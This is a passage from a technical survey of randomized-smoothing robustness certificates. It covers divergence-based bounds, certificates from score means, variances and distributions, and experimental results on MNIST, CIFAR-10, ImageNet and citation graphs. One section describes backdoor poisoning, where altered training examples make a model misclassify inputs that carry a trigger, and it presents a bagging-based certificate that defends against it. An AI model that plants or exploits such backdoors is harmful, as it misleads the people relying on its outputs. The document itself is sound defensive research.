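| KL, chi-squared or Rényi of order 2 | 0.202 | 0.668 | 1.797 |
| Rényi of order 1.5 | 0.202 | 0.674 | 1.903 |
| Total variation (hockey-stick, β = 1) | 0.251 | 0.771 | 1.318 |
| Hockey-stick, best β | 0.253 | 0.842 | 2.326 |
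| Standard certificate | 0.253 | 0.842 | 2.326 |

Total variation gives almost the exact radius when the vote is close, but a poor bound when the vote is nearly unanimous. The distance between (p_A, 1 − p_A) and an even split is p_A − ½, which is at most ½, so total variation cannot certify a radius above 1.35σ however confident the classifier is. The KL and Rényi divergences have no such limit, but the radii they certify are about 20% too small even when the vote is close.

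With two classes, imposing limits on all the Rényi orders together does no better than using the best single order. Each order sets a lower limit on the same number, ζ_A, and only the highest of these limits matters.

### Why hockey-stick divergences lose nothing

With p_A still at 0.8, the standard certificate covers a perturbation of length 0.7σ, but the KL certificate does not. The KL certificate fails because its enlarged set includes an impossible distribution that multiplies the density of P by 0.625 wherever the base classifier returns the winning class and by 2.5 everywhere else. This lowers the winning class's probability from 80% to 50%. The distribution is in the set because its KL divergence is 0.223, below the limit of 0.245 for a shift of 0.7σ.

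No shift of a Gaussian produces such a distribution. A real shift changes the density by a different factor at each distance along the perturbation, with very large factors far ahead of x and very small ones far behind. These extremes add to the KL divergence of the real shift and so raise the limit, but they have little effect on the vote. In the impossible distribution, all of the divergence that the limit allows goes toward changing the vote.

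A hockey-stick limit excludes it. At β = 1.425, the real shift has a hockey-stick divergence of 0.159 and the impossible distribution has 0.215.

This order also recovers the standard certificate directly. Let S be the region where the base classifier returns the other class, which has probability 1 − p_A under P. Since the hockey-stick divergence is the largest possible value of P′(S) − βP(S),

P′(S) ≤ β(1 − p_A) + D_β(P′‖P).

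For p_A = 0.8 and a shift of 0.842σ, the right-hand side at β = 1.425 is 0.285 + 0.215 = 0.5. The inequality is the dual bound from the previous section with β as the multiplier, so by strong duality the best β gives a tight bound.

If p_B is also available, a second inequality of the same kind, usually with a different β, limits how much the runner-up's probability can increase. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that bounds on the hockey-stick divergence at two well-chosen orders give the best certificate obtainable from p_A and p_B.

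Other f-divergences are weighted averages of hockey-stick divergences over all orders, with weight f''(β) at order β. The weight is 1/β for KL and 2 at every order for chi-squared. A distribution, such as the impossible one above, can satisfy a limit on this average while exceeding the true value at the one order that decides the vote, if it stays below the true value at others.

According to Rose and Oprea, the framework extends a certificate that Li, Chen and colleagues derived from Rényi divergence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019). That earlier information-theoretic analysis gave a smaller radius than the standard one, so for plain Gaussian noise and perturbations of limited Euclidean length, there is no reason to use anything except the standard formula. The other divergences are worth considering only when the exact comparison is hard.

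### Adding up several sources of noise

The exact comparison becomes hard when the noise has many parts. If the parts are independent, the Rényi divergence of the whole is the sum of the Rényi divergences of the parts. The same holds for KL divergence, while for chi-squared divergence the quantities 1 + χ² multiply. One can therefore compute the divergence of each part separately and combine the results with a sum or product, even if one part is Gaussian noise on pixels and another is random replacement of labels.

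Hockey-stick divergences do not combine as simply as Rényi divergences. Suppose 100 independent Gaussian parts each shift by 0.1σ, for a total shift of σ. Each part has a Rényi divergence of 0.005α, and the sum, 0.5α, is exactly the divergence for the whole. Total variation distance, which is a hockey-stick divergence, is 0.040 for each part and 0.38 for the whole. But from the 100 separate distances alone, we can conclude only that the total is at most 1 − (1 − 0.040)¹⁰⁰, or 0.98, which is useless for certification.

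Combining hockey-stick divergences exactly requires the whole profile, meaning the divergence at every order β. For two independent parts, Rose and Oprea take the density ratio Λ of the first part, evaluate the second part's divergence at order β/Λ, and average this over the first part's perturbed noise. At orders below 1, they use the version of the divergence without the subtracted term. If the first part is discrete, the average is a short sum.

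How much this extra work helps depends on the noise. Suppose the input consists of black and white pixels, each of which flips with probability 0.2, and the attacker may change one pixel. With two classes, p_A must be above 0.875 for the exact certificate, 0.916 for the Rényi divergence of order 2, and 0.950 for the KL divergence. Dvijotham and colleagues derived the Rényi formula for this kind of noise, and Rose and Oprea later supplied a closed form for the hockey-stick profile.

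*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses Lagrangian duality to derive a certificate for a general divergence, for networks that receive noise on both their weights and their inputs. An attacker who changes only the input does not change the weight noise, so if the two noises are independent, the divergence for the pair is the same as for the input noise alone. The weight noise then affects the certificate only through p_A and p_B.

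The profile also connects certification to differential privacy, which limits how much a randomized computation can depend on one person's data. An (ε, δ) privacy guarantee means that the hockey-stick divergence of order e^ε is at most δ. Researchers in that field call the profile a privacy profile. *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses privacy profiles to combine randomness in training with randomness at prediction time.

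One of their constructions, which Rose and Oprea rederive, splits the training data into separate buckets, trains a model on each, and draws one model at random for each noisy copy of the test image. Suppose there are 100 buckets, the attacker has corrupted data in 5 of them, and the test image has also moved by 0.5σ. A corrupted model may behave in any way, so it contributes a total variation distance of 1. The other models see only the shifted image, which contributes 0.197. The weighted average is

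0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.197 = 0.238,

and a two-class prediction is safe if p_A is above 0.738. The models need training only once, after which they can serve any number of test images.

### Certificates against backdoor poisoning

The most demanding use of the framework so far is Rose and Oprea's defence against backdoor poisoning. In this attack, an attacker alters part of the training data so that the model misclassifies any input that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. In their setting, the attacker may alter up to m of the n training examples. The setting also specifies whether the labels of these examples may change, and sets separate limits on how far each altered example and the test image may move.

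Here the input to the smoothed classifier is the whole training set together with the test image. To make each noisy copy, the procedure draws k training examples at random with replacement, and it can also add noise to their features, their labels and the test image. A new network is trained on each noisy training set, and its prediction counts as one vote. Drawing small subsets, known as bagging, keeps most of the altered examples out of any one network's training data.

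The Neyman–Pearson approach fails here because the noise is a mixture of n^k distributions, one for every possible draw, which makes the density ratio intractable. But f-divergences are jointly convex, so if each draw from the original data is paired with the same draw from the altered data, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between the paired distributions.

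For Gaussian noise, each pair depends only on s, the number of altered examples in the draw. If each altered example moves by at most a and the test image by at most b, the shift is at most √(a²s + b²)/σ. The average over n^k draws then shrinks to k + 1 terms:

τ = Σ Pr(s) × D_f( √(a²s + b²)/σ ),

where D_f(t) is the divergence for a Gaussian shift of t, and s follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability m/n.

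In one of their settings, the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 MNIST training images. Draws have 100 images, σ is 1, and both a and b are 1. If the attacker alters 2% of the images, a draw contains two altered images on average, and 13% of draws contain none. The average total variation distance is 0.59. A certificate based on total variation can't tolerate an average above one half, so it certifies nothing here. At β = 4 the average hockey-stick divergence is about 0.32, which certifies any test image whose winning class has more than about 95.5% of the votes.

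In the experiments, the bagged classifier keeps a certified accuracy above 45% on this task with 2% of the training images altered. RAB, an earlier defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without bagging, and its certified accuracy becomes trivial beyond 0.5%. RAB does worse because the total shift is much larger without bagging. Altering 260 images by 1 each moves the full training set by √260, or about 16 times the noise at σ = 1, but moves a typical draw by less than twice the noise.

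Adding noise to the training data helps only when the change to each example is limited. Bagging alone certifies a prediction if p_A − p_B is more than twice the probability that a draw contains an altered example, however much that example changes. On the full ten-digit MNIST task, adding Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 certified a substantially larger share of altered examples than bagging alone when each could move by 1, but the advantage almost vanished when each could move by 2. Stronger noise would cover larger changes, but the networks would learn less from each image and their votes would be less decisive.

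Noise on the labels is even riskier, because each example has only one label. Label noise improved on plain bagging only on the two binary tasks, which were separating 1s from 7s and airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s, it extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set with draws of 30 images. Bagging alone with draws of that size can certify at most 2.3%, even if every vote agrees, because beyond that more than half of the draws contain an altered image.

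The results for different noise distributions match what Yang and colleagues had found for ordinary adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise was the best general choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit was on the sum of absolute pixel changes and less than 1.2% of the examples were altered. Under the same limit, Laplace noise slightly beat Gaussian noise when about 1.5% or more of the examples were altered.

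The averaging step can make the certified radius smaller than it needs to be. The averaged divergence would be exact for a learner that also received the training-set positions picked in each draw. A real learner receives only the noisy examples, so the attacker may have less influence than the certificate allows for. For bagging without noise, the step does not reduce the radius as long as all the examples are distinct, and Rose and Oprea recover the earlier bagging certificate exactly. They also match BagFlip, a 2022 method for discrete noise, whose certificate is already computed as if the learner received the positions.

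Training a network for each vote is a larger obstacle in practice. The experiments used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The divergences make the noise tractable, but p_A and p_B are still the only measurements. Rose and Oprea suggest using further properties of the data or the base learner to obtain stronger certificates.

### Using every score in the sample

The full-information mode does use more measurements. Let ψ(z) be the quantity whose average has to stay positive. With two classes and score averaging, it is the winning class's score on the noisy copy z minus one half. The worst case is now the smallest average of ψ under any distribution within the divergence limit. In terms of the density ratio u, the problem is to

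minimise E_P[ u(z)ψ(z) ]

subject to E_P[u] = 1, E_P[f(u)] ≤ τ, and u(z) ≥ 0 at every z.

In contrast to the linear program of the previous section, the classifier is now fixed and the distribution varies.

Attach a multiplier κ to the first constraint and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the second. The expression to minimise becomes

κ − λτ − E_P[ u(z)(κ − ψ(z)) − λf(u(z)) ].

Each point can now be treated separately. At every z, the worst u is the one that makes the bracket as large as possible. The largest value of su − g(u) over all u is the convex conjugate of g at s, written g*(s), and geometrically it is the greatest height of a line with slope s above the graph of g. Here g is λf and s is κ − ψ(z), which gives the dual problem

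maximise κ − λτ − E_P[ (λf)*(κ − ψ(z)) ] over κ and λ ≥ 0.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that ψ has a non-negative average under every distribution in the set exactly when this maximum is non-negative. The problem has two unknowns, or one more for each additional divergence. For the KL divergence the best κ has a formula, and the guaranteed average of ψ is the largest value over λ > 0 of

−λτ − λ ln E_P[ exp(−ψ(z)/λ) ].

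If a two-class model gives the winning class a score of 0.9 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other 20%, the average score for that class is 0.8. From this average alone, the KL divergence bound certifies a radius of 0.668σ, and the standard formula certifies 0.842σ.

Knowing the full distribution of scores rules out many of the cases those certificates have to allow for. For the average score to fall to one half, the share of copies that score 0.9 would have to drop from 80% to 20%. That requires a KL divergence of 0.832, which a Gaussian shift reaches only at 1.29σ. The extra measurement therefore nearly doubles the KL radius and puts it well above the standard one. The KL bound is still loose, since an exact treatment of the same two score levels gives 1.68σ.

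The gain depends on the scores lying strictly between 0 and 1. If the model scored 1 on 80% of the copies and 0 on the rest, the average score would determine the whole distribution of scores. With hard votes, ψ is +1 for the winning class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for any other class, so p_A and p_B always determine its whole distribution. The full-information mode then gives the same certificate as the program with three unknowns.

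As before, one draws noisy copies of x from P, but records the score on each instead of the vote. As with the earlier dual, any multipliers give a valid bound, so one can tune κ and λ on a first batch of copies and use a fresh batch to compute an upper confidence bound on the expectation in the dual. Reusing the first batch for this confidence bound would be unsound without a further correction, because tuning favours multipliers that happen to do well on that batch.

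Low scores dominate this expectation. At the example's radius of 1.29σ, the best λ is 0.18. Compared with a copy that scores 0.9, a copy that scores 0.4 has 16 times the weight, and one that scores 0 would have about 147 times the weight. Even if no copy in the sample scores 0, the confidence bound has to allow for a small share of all copies doing so, which can reduce the gain unless the sample is large.

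The chi-squared divergence gives a bound that is less sensitive to rare low scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ψ cannot fall by more than √τ times its standard deviation under P. The certificate therefore needs only the mean and variance of the scores, and in the example it gives a radius of 1.09σ.

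## Certifying the average score from its mean and variance

The chi-squared bound at the end of the previous section certifies the average score from the mean and variance of the scores. Both can be estimated from the same model runs, so measuring the variance takes no extra queries. If the scores barely vary under the noise, a small shift of the noise cannot lower their average by much.

### What the mean alone certifies

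Let μ be the winning class's average score on noisy copies of x. The scores of all classes add up to 1, so the prediction cannot change while this average stays above one half. Kumar and colleagues show that under Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length r leaves the average no lower than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) − r/σ ).

The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(μ), and the worst case is again a half-space, with a score of 1 on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other. If scores range from a to b, the worst case takes the values b and a. One applies the formula to (μ − a)/(b − a) and converts the result back to the original scale.

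Suppose a two-class model gives the winning class a score of 0.9 on 60% of the noisy copies of an input and 0.6 on the other 40%. The mean score is 0.78, which certifies a radius of 0.77σ. The worst-case model with this mean gives a score of 1 on 78% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.15 for the actual model.

The same bound can guarantee a level of confidence as well as a prediction. In the example, the average score stays above 0.6 for every perturbation shorter than 0.52σ.

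### Adding the variance

Let s(z) be the winning class's score on the noisy copy z, and let v be the variance of this score under P. As before, u(z) is the density of the perturbed noise divided by the density of P. The average score after the perturbation, μ′, is the average of u(z)s(z) under P. Because u averages to 1,

μ′ − μ = E_P[ (u(z) − 1)(s(z) − μ) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most the square root of E_P[(u − 1)²] times E_P[(s − μ)²]. The first factor is the chi-squared divergence χ² and the second is v, so

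μ′ ≥ μ − √(v χ²).

For a Gaussian shift of length r, χ² is exp(r²/σ²) − 1. Requiring the right-hand side to exceed one half and solving for r gives the certified radius

R = σ √( ln( 1 + (μ − ½)²/v ) ).

In the example, v is 0.0216 and R is 1.24σ, about 60% larger than the radius certified from the mean alone. Replacing ½ with 0.6 in the formula shows that the average score stays above 0.6 out to 0.96σ. For the model of Kumar and colleagues that scores 0.55 on every copy, v is zero and the radius is infinite.

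Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, derived this certificate from the dual of an optimization problem. They minimise the average score after the perturbation over all functions whose mean is at least μ and whose variance is at most v. Their printed theorem and their corollary for Gaussian noise omit the square on μ − ½, although the proof and the corollaries for binary data include it. Without the square, the formula would certify a hard vote with p_A = 0.8 out to 1.03σ, but a half-space classifier with that p_A changes its prediction at 0.842σ.

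The functions in their problem may take any real value, which keeps the solution simple but makes the radius smaller than necessary. The worst case is the function

μ − √(v/χ²) (u(z) − 1).

In the example, at the certified radius of 1.24σ, this function falls to 0.43 at 2σ from x in the direction of the perturbation. Beyond 2.56σ it is negative, which an actual score cannot be. Restricting the functions to values between 0 and 1 would exclude it and give a larger radius, but the formula would be more complicated.

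For this reason, the mean alone sometimes certifies a larger radius than the mean and variance together. With a mean of 0.78, the variance formula gives the larger radius only if the standard deviation is below 0.31. Both formulas apply to the same smoothed classifier, so one can use the larger radius as long as the confidence bounds used in both hold simultaneously.

The radius also grows slowly as the standard deviation of the scores falls. With a mean score of 0.78, certifying a radius of 2σ requires a standard deviation of at most 0.038, and certifying 3σ requires at most 0.003.

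### Hard votes and averaged scores

With hard votes, the variance adds no information. Each vote is 1 with probability p_A and 0 otherwise, so its variance is always p_A(1 − p_A). Substituting this into the formula for R gives the chi-squared radius from the previous section. At p_A = 0.8, this radius is 0.668σ, less than the standard 0.842σ, because the bound again allows for functions with impossible values.

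Voting can certify a larger radius than averaging scores, even when the certificate for the average uses the variance. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, every noisy copy votes for the winning class. Hard-vote smoothing would therefore reach the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ with 100,000 copies, about three times the radius from the mean and variance. The two radii belong to different smoothed classifiers, and neither guarantees the other classifier's prediction. The hard-vote radius also does not guarantee that the model stays confident.

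Averaging does better than voting when the winning class loses only narrowly on the copies where it loses. Suppose it scores 1 on 60% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest. Voting gives p_A = 0.6 and a radius of 0.25σ. The average score is 0.796, which certifies a radius of 0.83σ by itself and 0.94σ with the variance.

Schuchardt and colleagues compared the variance certificate with the hard-vote certificate for Gaussian noise, assuming the largest variance possible for each mean. Even then, the variance certificate was stronger when the model misclassified some noisy copies but was confident on the others. The hard-vote certificate was stronger when the model classified almost every copy correctly, though not always confidently.

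### Many predictions from one input

Schuchardt and colleagues developed the variance certificate for models that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel of an image or every node of a graph. An attacker must choose a single perturbation for all of these predictions. A collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many of them remain unchanged under that perturbation.

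Each prediction often depends mainly on nearby parts of the input. Localized smoothing therefore uses different noise for different groups of predictions, with weak noise on the parts that matter most to a group and strong noise elsewhere. Changing a distant part then has little effect on a prediction, so the attacker must divide the perturbation among the regions under attack. A mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, finds the division that leaves the fewest predictions certified.

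The program needs a separate certificate for each prediction, in the form of a weighted sum of changes that must stay below a limit. Certificates of this form already existed for Gaussian noise. For binary data, the time needed to compute existing exact certificates grows exponentially with the number of noise levels, and localized smoothing uses many.

The variance certificate avoids this problem because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent bits, so its logarithm adds. If the noise flips a bit with probability θ, an attacker who flips that bit uses up

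w = ln( (1 − θ)²/θ + θ²/(1 − θ) ).

The prediction is safe if the weights of the changed bits add up to less than ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/v). Computing this takes time proportional to the number of bits.

If the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 came from noise of this kind, the limit would be 1.53. A bit with θ = 0.2 has a weight of 1.18, and one with θ = 0.4 has a weight of 0.15. The certificate would cover changes to one bit with θ = 0.2, to nine bits with θ = 0.4, or to one bit with θ = 0.2 and two with θ = 0.4.

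Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on Citeseer, a citation network whose nodes have binary attributes. They divided the graph into five clusters and drew 100,000 noisy copies for each. They compared the method with a 2020 certificate by Bojchevski and colleagues, which used hard votes, the same noise everywhere and all 500,000 copies.

Against an attacker who deletes attributes, localized smoothing gave average certified radii up to three times as large. Its most accurate models were also about 7 percentage points more accurate than the best models with uniform noise levels. This accuracy advantage remained when both methods used the variance certificate, so it came from localizing the noise. On Cora-ML, another citation network, increasing the average radius by 20% lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

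The variance certificate also beat the older certificate on Citeseer deletions without localization. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the variance, because one method averaged scores and the other counted votes.

The variance certificate did much worse against an attacker who adds attributes. With a graph convolutional network on Citeseer, its average radii were at least 50% smaller than the best from the older certificate. The noise in these experiments added each missing attribute with only 1% probability, to avoid filling a sparse graph with false attributes.

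Suppose the noise also deletes existing attributes with probability 0.8. An attribute the attacker adds then appears in 20% of the noisy copies instead of 1%. The density ratio for those copies is 20, and the chi-squared divergence squares it. Adding an attribute therefore has a weight of 1.54, while deleting one has a weight of 0.20. With the limit of 1.53 from the example, the certificate would cover seven deletions but no additions.

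The image-segmentation experiments used Gaussian noise and hard votes, so they don't test the variance certificate.

### Estimating the mean and variance

A valid certificate needs a lower confidence bound on μ and an upper one on v. Schuchardt and colleagues get both from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It guarantees that, with probability 1 − α, the observed share of the n copies that score below a threshold is within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the true share, at every threshold simultaneously. For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the error is at most 0.62 percentage points.

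Setting the scores as low as these limits allow gives a lower bound on the mean. Setting them as far from a chosen reference value as the limits allow gives an upper bound on their average squared distance from that value. This is also an upper bound on the variance v, because the average squared distance from any fixed value is at least the variance.

If exactly 60% of 100,000 copies score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, a reference value of 0.78 gives a certified radius of 1.17σ instead of 1.24σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius falls to 0.77σ. Most of the loss occurs because the inequality allows for a small share of copies scoring 0.

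Other inequalities use the observed variance to narrow the estimate of the mean. Hoeffding's inequality does not. It places the lower bound √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) below the sample mean, however steady the scores are. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, subtracts

√( 2S ln(2/α)/n ) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance. When S is small, the second term dominates, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

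In the example with 100,000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.0059 from the mean and the empirical Bernstein inequality subtracts 0.0020. The radius certified from the mean alone hardly changes, from 0.75σ with Hoeffding's inequality to 0.77σ with empirical Bernstein. Even if the mean were known exactly, it would certify no more than 0.77σ. For this input, using the variance in the certificate itself helps far more than using it to estimate the mean.

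One can also apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to both the scores and their squared distances from 0.78, using half of α for each. This gives a certified radius of 1.23σ with 100,000 copies and 0.93σ with 1,000. The reference value, 0.78, has to come from an earlier batch of copies.

Better estimates of the mean matter more when the scores are close to 1. The following table gives the largest radius each method can certify with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Each method reaches its largest radius when every copy scores 1.

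| Statistic and confidence bound | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| Hard votes, Clopper–Pearson | 3.81σ |
| Mean score, empirical Bernstein | 3.57σ |
| Mean score, Hoeffding | 2.52σ |
| Mean and variance, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 1.92σ |

### Choosing how the model's outputs become scores

A network's raw outputs, called logits, are not probabilities. A function called softmax usually converts them into scores. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax changes how extreme the scores are. Lower temperatures make them more extreme, and a very low temperature turns them into hard votes.

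In the example, a temperature of 0.25 would change the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.9998 and 0.835. The mean alone would then certify 1.51σ, more than the mean and variance together certified before the change. But with scores of 1 and 0.49, a low temperature pushes the 0.49 toward 0, and the radius shrinks toward the 0.25σ that hard votes certify.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, choose the conversion separately for each input. They try softmax, hard votes and sparsemax (which sets low scores to exactly zero) at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. More extreme scores put the winning class further ahead but usually vary more, which widens the empirical Bernstein bound. They use a first batch of noisy copies to pick the conversion with the largest estimated radius, then compute the certificate for that conversion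 from a fresh batch. The certificate uses the average scores of the top two classes, so variance affects it only through the confidence bounds on those averages.

They tested the procedure on a model that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, which uses a diffusion model to remove much of the noise before classification. The comparison method used hard votes and Clopper–Pearson bounds on the same model. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy across three noise levels.

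| Data set and method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hard votes | 86.7% | 58.3% | 29.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, chosen conversion | 88.5% | 60.2% | 32.4% | – | – |
| ImageNet, hard votes | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, chosen conversion | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% | 27.4% | 14.3% |

The gains are between zero and three percentage points. Certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies took 7.0 seconds instead of 6.5.

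Some of the gain may come from the runner-up's score rather than the variance. On a sample of ImageNet images, the two-class formula gave the same radius as the one-class formula at σ = 0.25 but a larger radius under stronger noise. The full procedure also improved most under strong noise.

Choosing a conversion for each input also weakens the guarantee. The certificate covers a smoothed classifier with one fixed conversion. After an attacker alters the input, the procedure runs again and may choose a different conversion, and the original certificate doesn't cover the resulting prediction. Fixing one conversion for all inputs in advance would avoid this but might lose some of the gain.

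*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) replaces the empirical Bernstein bound with a tighter one based on betting. The method tests each possible value of the mean by placing imaginary bets that would be fair if that value were correct. It rejects a value when the bets win more than chance could plausibly explain. Liang also bounds the average, over all copies, of the gap between each copy's top score and its next highest, so there is no need for a separate bound for every class.

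For the certificate based on Φ⁻¹, however, Liang applies an approximation of Φ⁻¹ to each copy's scores before averaging, which can overstate the radius. Suppose a two-class model gives one class a score of 0.999 on a half-space that contains 80% of the copies and 0.001 elsewhere. Its prediction changes at 0.84σ, but applying a third-order Taylor approximation before averaging would certify 0.95σ.

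### Steady scores from smooth models

The variance of a score depends partly on how smooth the base classifier is. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality its variance under Gaussian noise is at most σ²L². For example, with L = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation is at most 0.1. Training on noisy images, or removing the noise before classification, tends to lower L.

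Delattre and colleagues also used a known Lipschitz constant directly in the certificate. The constant limits how fast the base classifier's scores can change, and the noise limits how fast their average can change. Combining the two limits gives a radius up to 26% larger than either gives alone. On CIFAR-10, with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 39% with both limits, compared with 27% using only the network's constant and 28% using only the limit due to the noise. The 28% comes from a simpler formula than the standard certificate, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage over ordinary smoothing.

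Delattre and colleagues (2025) concluded that better confidence intervals cannot fully explain the gap between certified robustness and robustness to actual attacks. They therefore derived another certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant for the base classifier. Computing the exact constant is intractable for most networks, and easily computed bounds are often far too high. Noisy queries cannot establish the constant either, because a score can change sharply between the sampled points.

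## Certifying from the whole distribution of scores

The variance formula is pessimistic partly because it allows for scores that no model could produce, such as negative ones. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by using the distribution of the sampled scores. Their certificate uses the share of noisy copies that score above 0.5, above 0.6 and so on, for any number of levels, instead of a mean and a variance. It covers the same score-averaging classifier and needs no extra queries.

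### From score levels to a bound on the average

Choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_k between 0 and 1, and let pⱼ be the probability that the winning class scores at least sⱼ on a noisy copy of x. Rounding every score down to the nearest level can only lower the average. A rounded score is a sum of steps, because a copy that reaches sⱼ gains the step from sⱼ₋₁ to sⱼ, starting from s₀ = 0. The average score at x is therefore at least

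Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) pⱼ.

Whether a copy scores at least sⱼ is a yes-or-no question, so each level works like a hard vote, and the half-space argument behind the standard certificate applies to it. After a perturbation of length r, the probability of a "yes" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ). Adding up the steps gives a lower bound on the new average score μ′:

μ′ ≥ Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ( Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ ).

This is Theorem 2 of Kumar and colleagues, written for scores between 0 and 1. If the lowest possible score is a, one sets s₀ = a and adds a to the sum. The bound falls as r grows, so a binary search finds the radius at which it reaches one half or any other cut-off.

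Take the input from the previous section, which scores 0.9 on 60% of its noisy copies and 0.6 on the other 40%. With levels at 0.6 and 0.9, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.6, and the bound is

0.6 + 0.3 Φ( 0.253 − r/σ ).

At r = σ this is 0.668, and it doesn't fall below 0.6 at any distance, because Gaussian noise can reach every point. If a noisy copy of x scores below 0.6 with probability exactly zero, so does a noisy copy of any other input. The certified radius is therefore unlimited, compared with 0.77σ from the mean alone and 1.24σ from the mean and variance.

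### Why the bound is tight

The worst-case score function decreases in steps along the direction of the perturbation. For each level, the points that score at least sⱼ form a half-space whose boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pⱼ) from x. Fewer copies reach the higher levels, so these half-spaces are nested. In the example, the score is 0.9 up to a flat boundary 0.25σ ahead of x and 0.6 beyond it.

This function minimises all the probabilities at once, which usually isn't possible. It also matches the measured pⱼ exactly, so no certificate that uses only the pⱼ can guarantee a higher average. A better guarantee would need information about where the high and low scores lie, which the distribution of scores does not contain.

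Theorem 2 also gives the exact radius of 1.68σ quoted earlier for a model that scores 0.9 on 80% of the copies and 0.4 on the rest. The KL divergence certified only 1.29σ for that model.

### What sampling does to an unlimited radius

In practice, a lower confidence bound has to replace each pⱼ. Kumar and colleagues get all these bounds at once from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a single band around the observed shares that holds at every level. For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the margin is again 0.0062. The inequality holds for any distribution, and adding levels does not widen the band. Applying Hoeffding's inequality separately to 1,000 levels and dividing α among them would require a margin of 0.0083.

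Since the band covers every threshold, one can also choose the levels after seeing the scores. Kumar and colleagues sort the scores, set the lowest level at the lowest observed score, and place the rest so that the same number of scores falls between each pair of neighbouring levels.

If exactly 60% of 100,000 copies score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, the lower bounds are 0.994 for p₁ and 0.594 for p₂. The certified radius is then 1.68σ, which is no longer unlimited but is still well above the 1.17σ certified from the mean and variance with the same inequality.

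Nearly all of the reduction in the radius comes from the error in p₁. Every copy in the sample scored at least 0.6, but the band allows for 0.62% of all copies scoring 0. The worst-case function places these zeros beyond a boundary 2.50σ from x in the direction of the perturbation. A perturbation of 1.68σ moves the centre of the noise much closer to that boundary, which raises the share of copies scoring 0 from 0.62% to 20%. The error in p₂ is equally large but reduces the radius by less than 0.01σ.

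The certificate needs only lower bounds, so a one-sided version of the inequality is enough. It raises the radius only slightly, to 1.69σ.

Treating the two levels as ordinary votes gives a larger improvement. The band has the same width everywhere, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter when all the copies agree. If the levels of 0.6 and 0.9 come from an earlier batch, one can compute a Clopper–Pearson bound at each level, using α/2 for each. The next table compares the two approaches on the example.

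| Noisy copies | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band | 0.92σ | 1.33σ | 1.68σ | 2.00σ |
| Separate Clopper–Pearson bounds | 1.59σ | 2.24σ | 2.83σ | 3.36σ |

Separate bounds with 1,000 copies certify almost as much as the band does with 100,000. But two levels suit this input unusually well. If the scores were spread over a wide range, rounding them to a few fixed levels would lose more, and using many levels would leave a smaller share of α for each.

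### Average score and margin

Kumar and colleagues certify two measures of confidence. The first is the average score of the winning class, as above. The second is the average margin, where the margin on each noisy copy is the score of the winning class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin can range from −1 to 1, so the same theorem applies with a = −1. The prediction is safe as long as the average margin is positive.

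With two classes, the margin is one less than twice the score, and both measures give the same radius. With more classes, the margin can certify inputs that the average score cannot. Suppose every copy gives three classes the scores 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The winning class's average score is below one half, so it certifies nothing. The margin is 0.15 on every copy, which certifies a radius of 1.38σ with 100,000 copies.

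The average margin can understate the lead if different classes come second on different copies. If the winning class always scores 0.45 while two rivals swap scores of 0.40 and 0.15 from one copy to the next, the average margin is 0.05. But each rival averages only 0.275, so the real lead is 0.175.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They certified each network at the noise level it was trained on, 0.25 or 0.50, using 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. They plotted certified accuracy against the radius for several cut-offs on the average score and on the margin. The comparison method used only the mean score, with a lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

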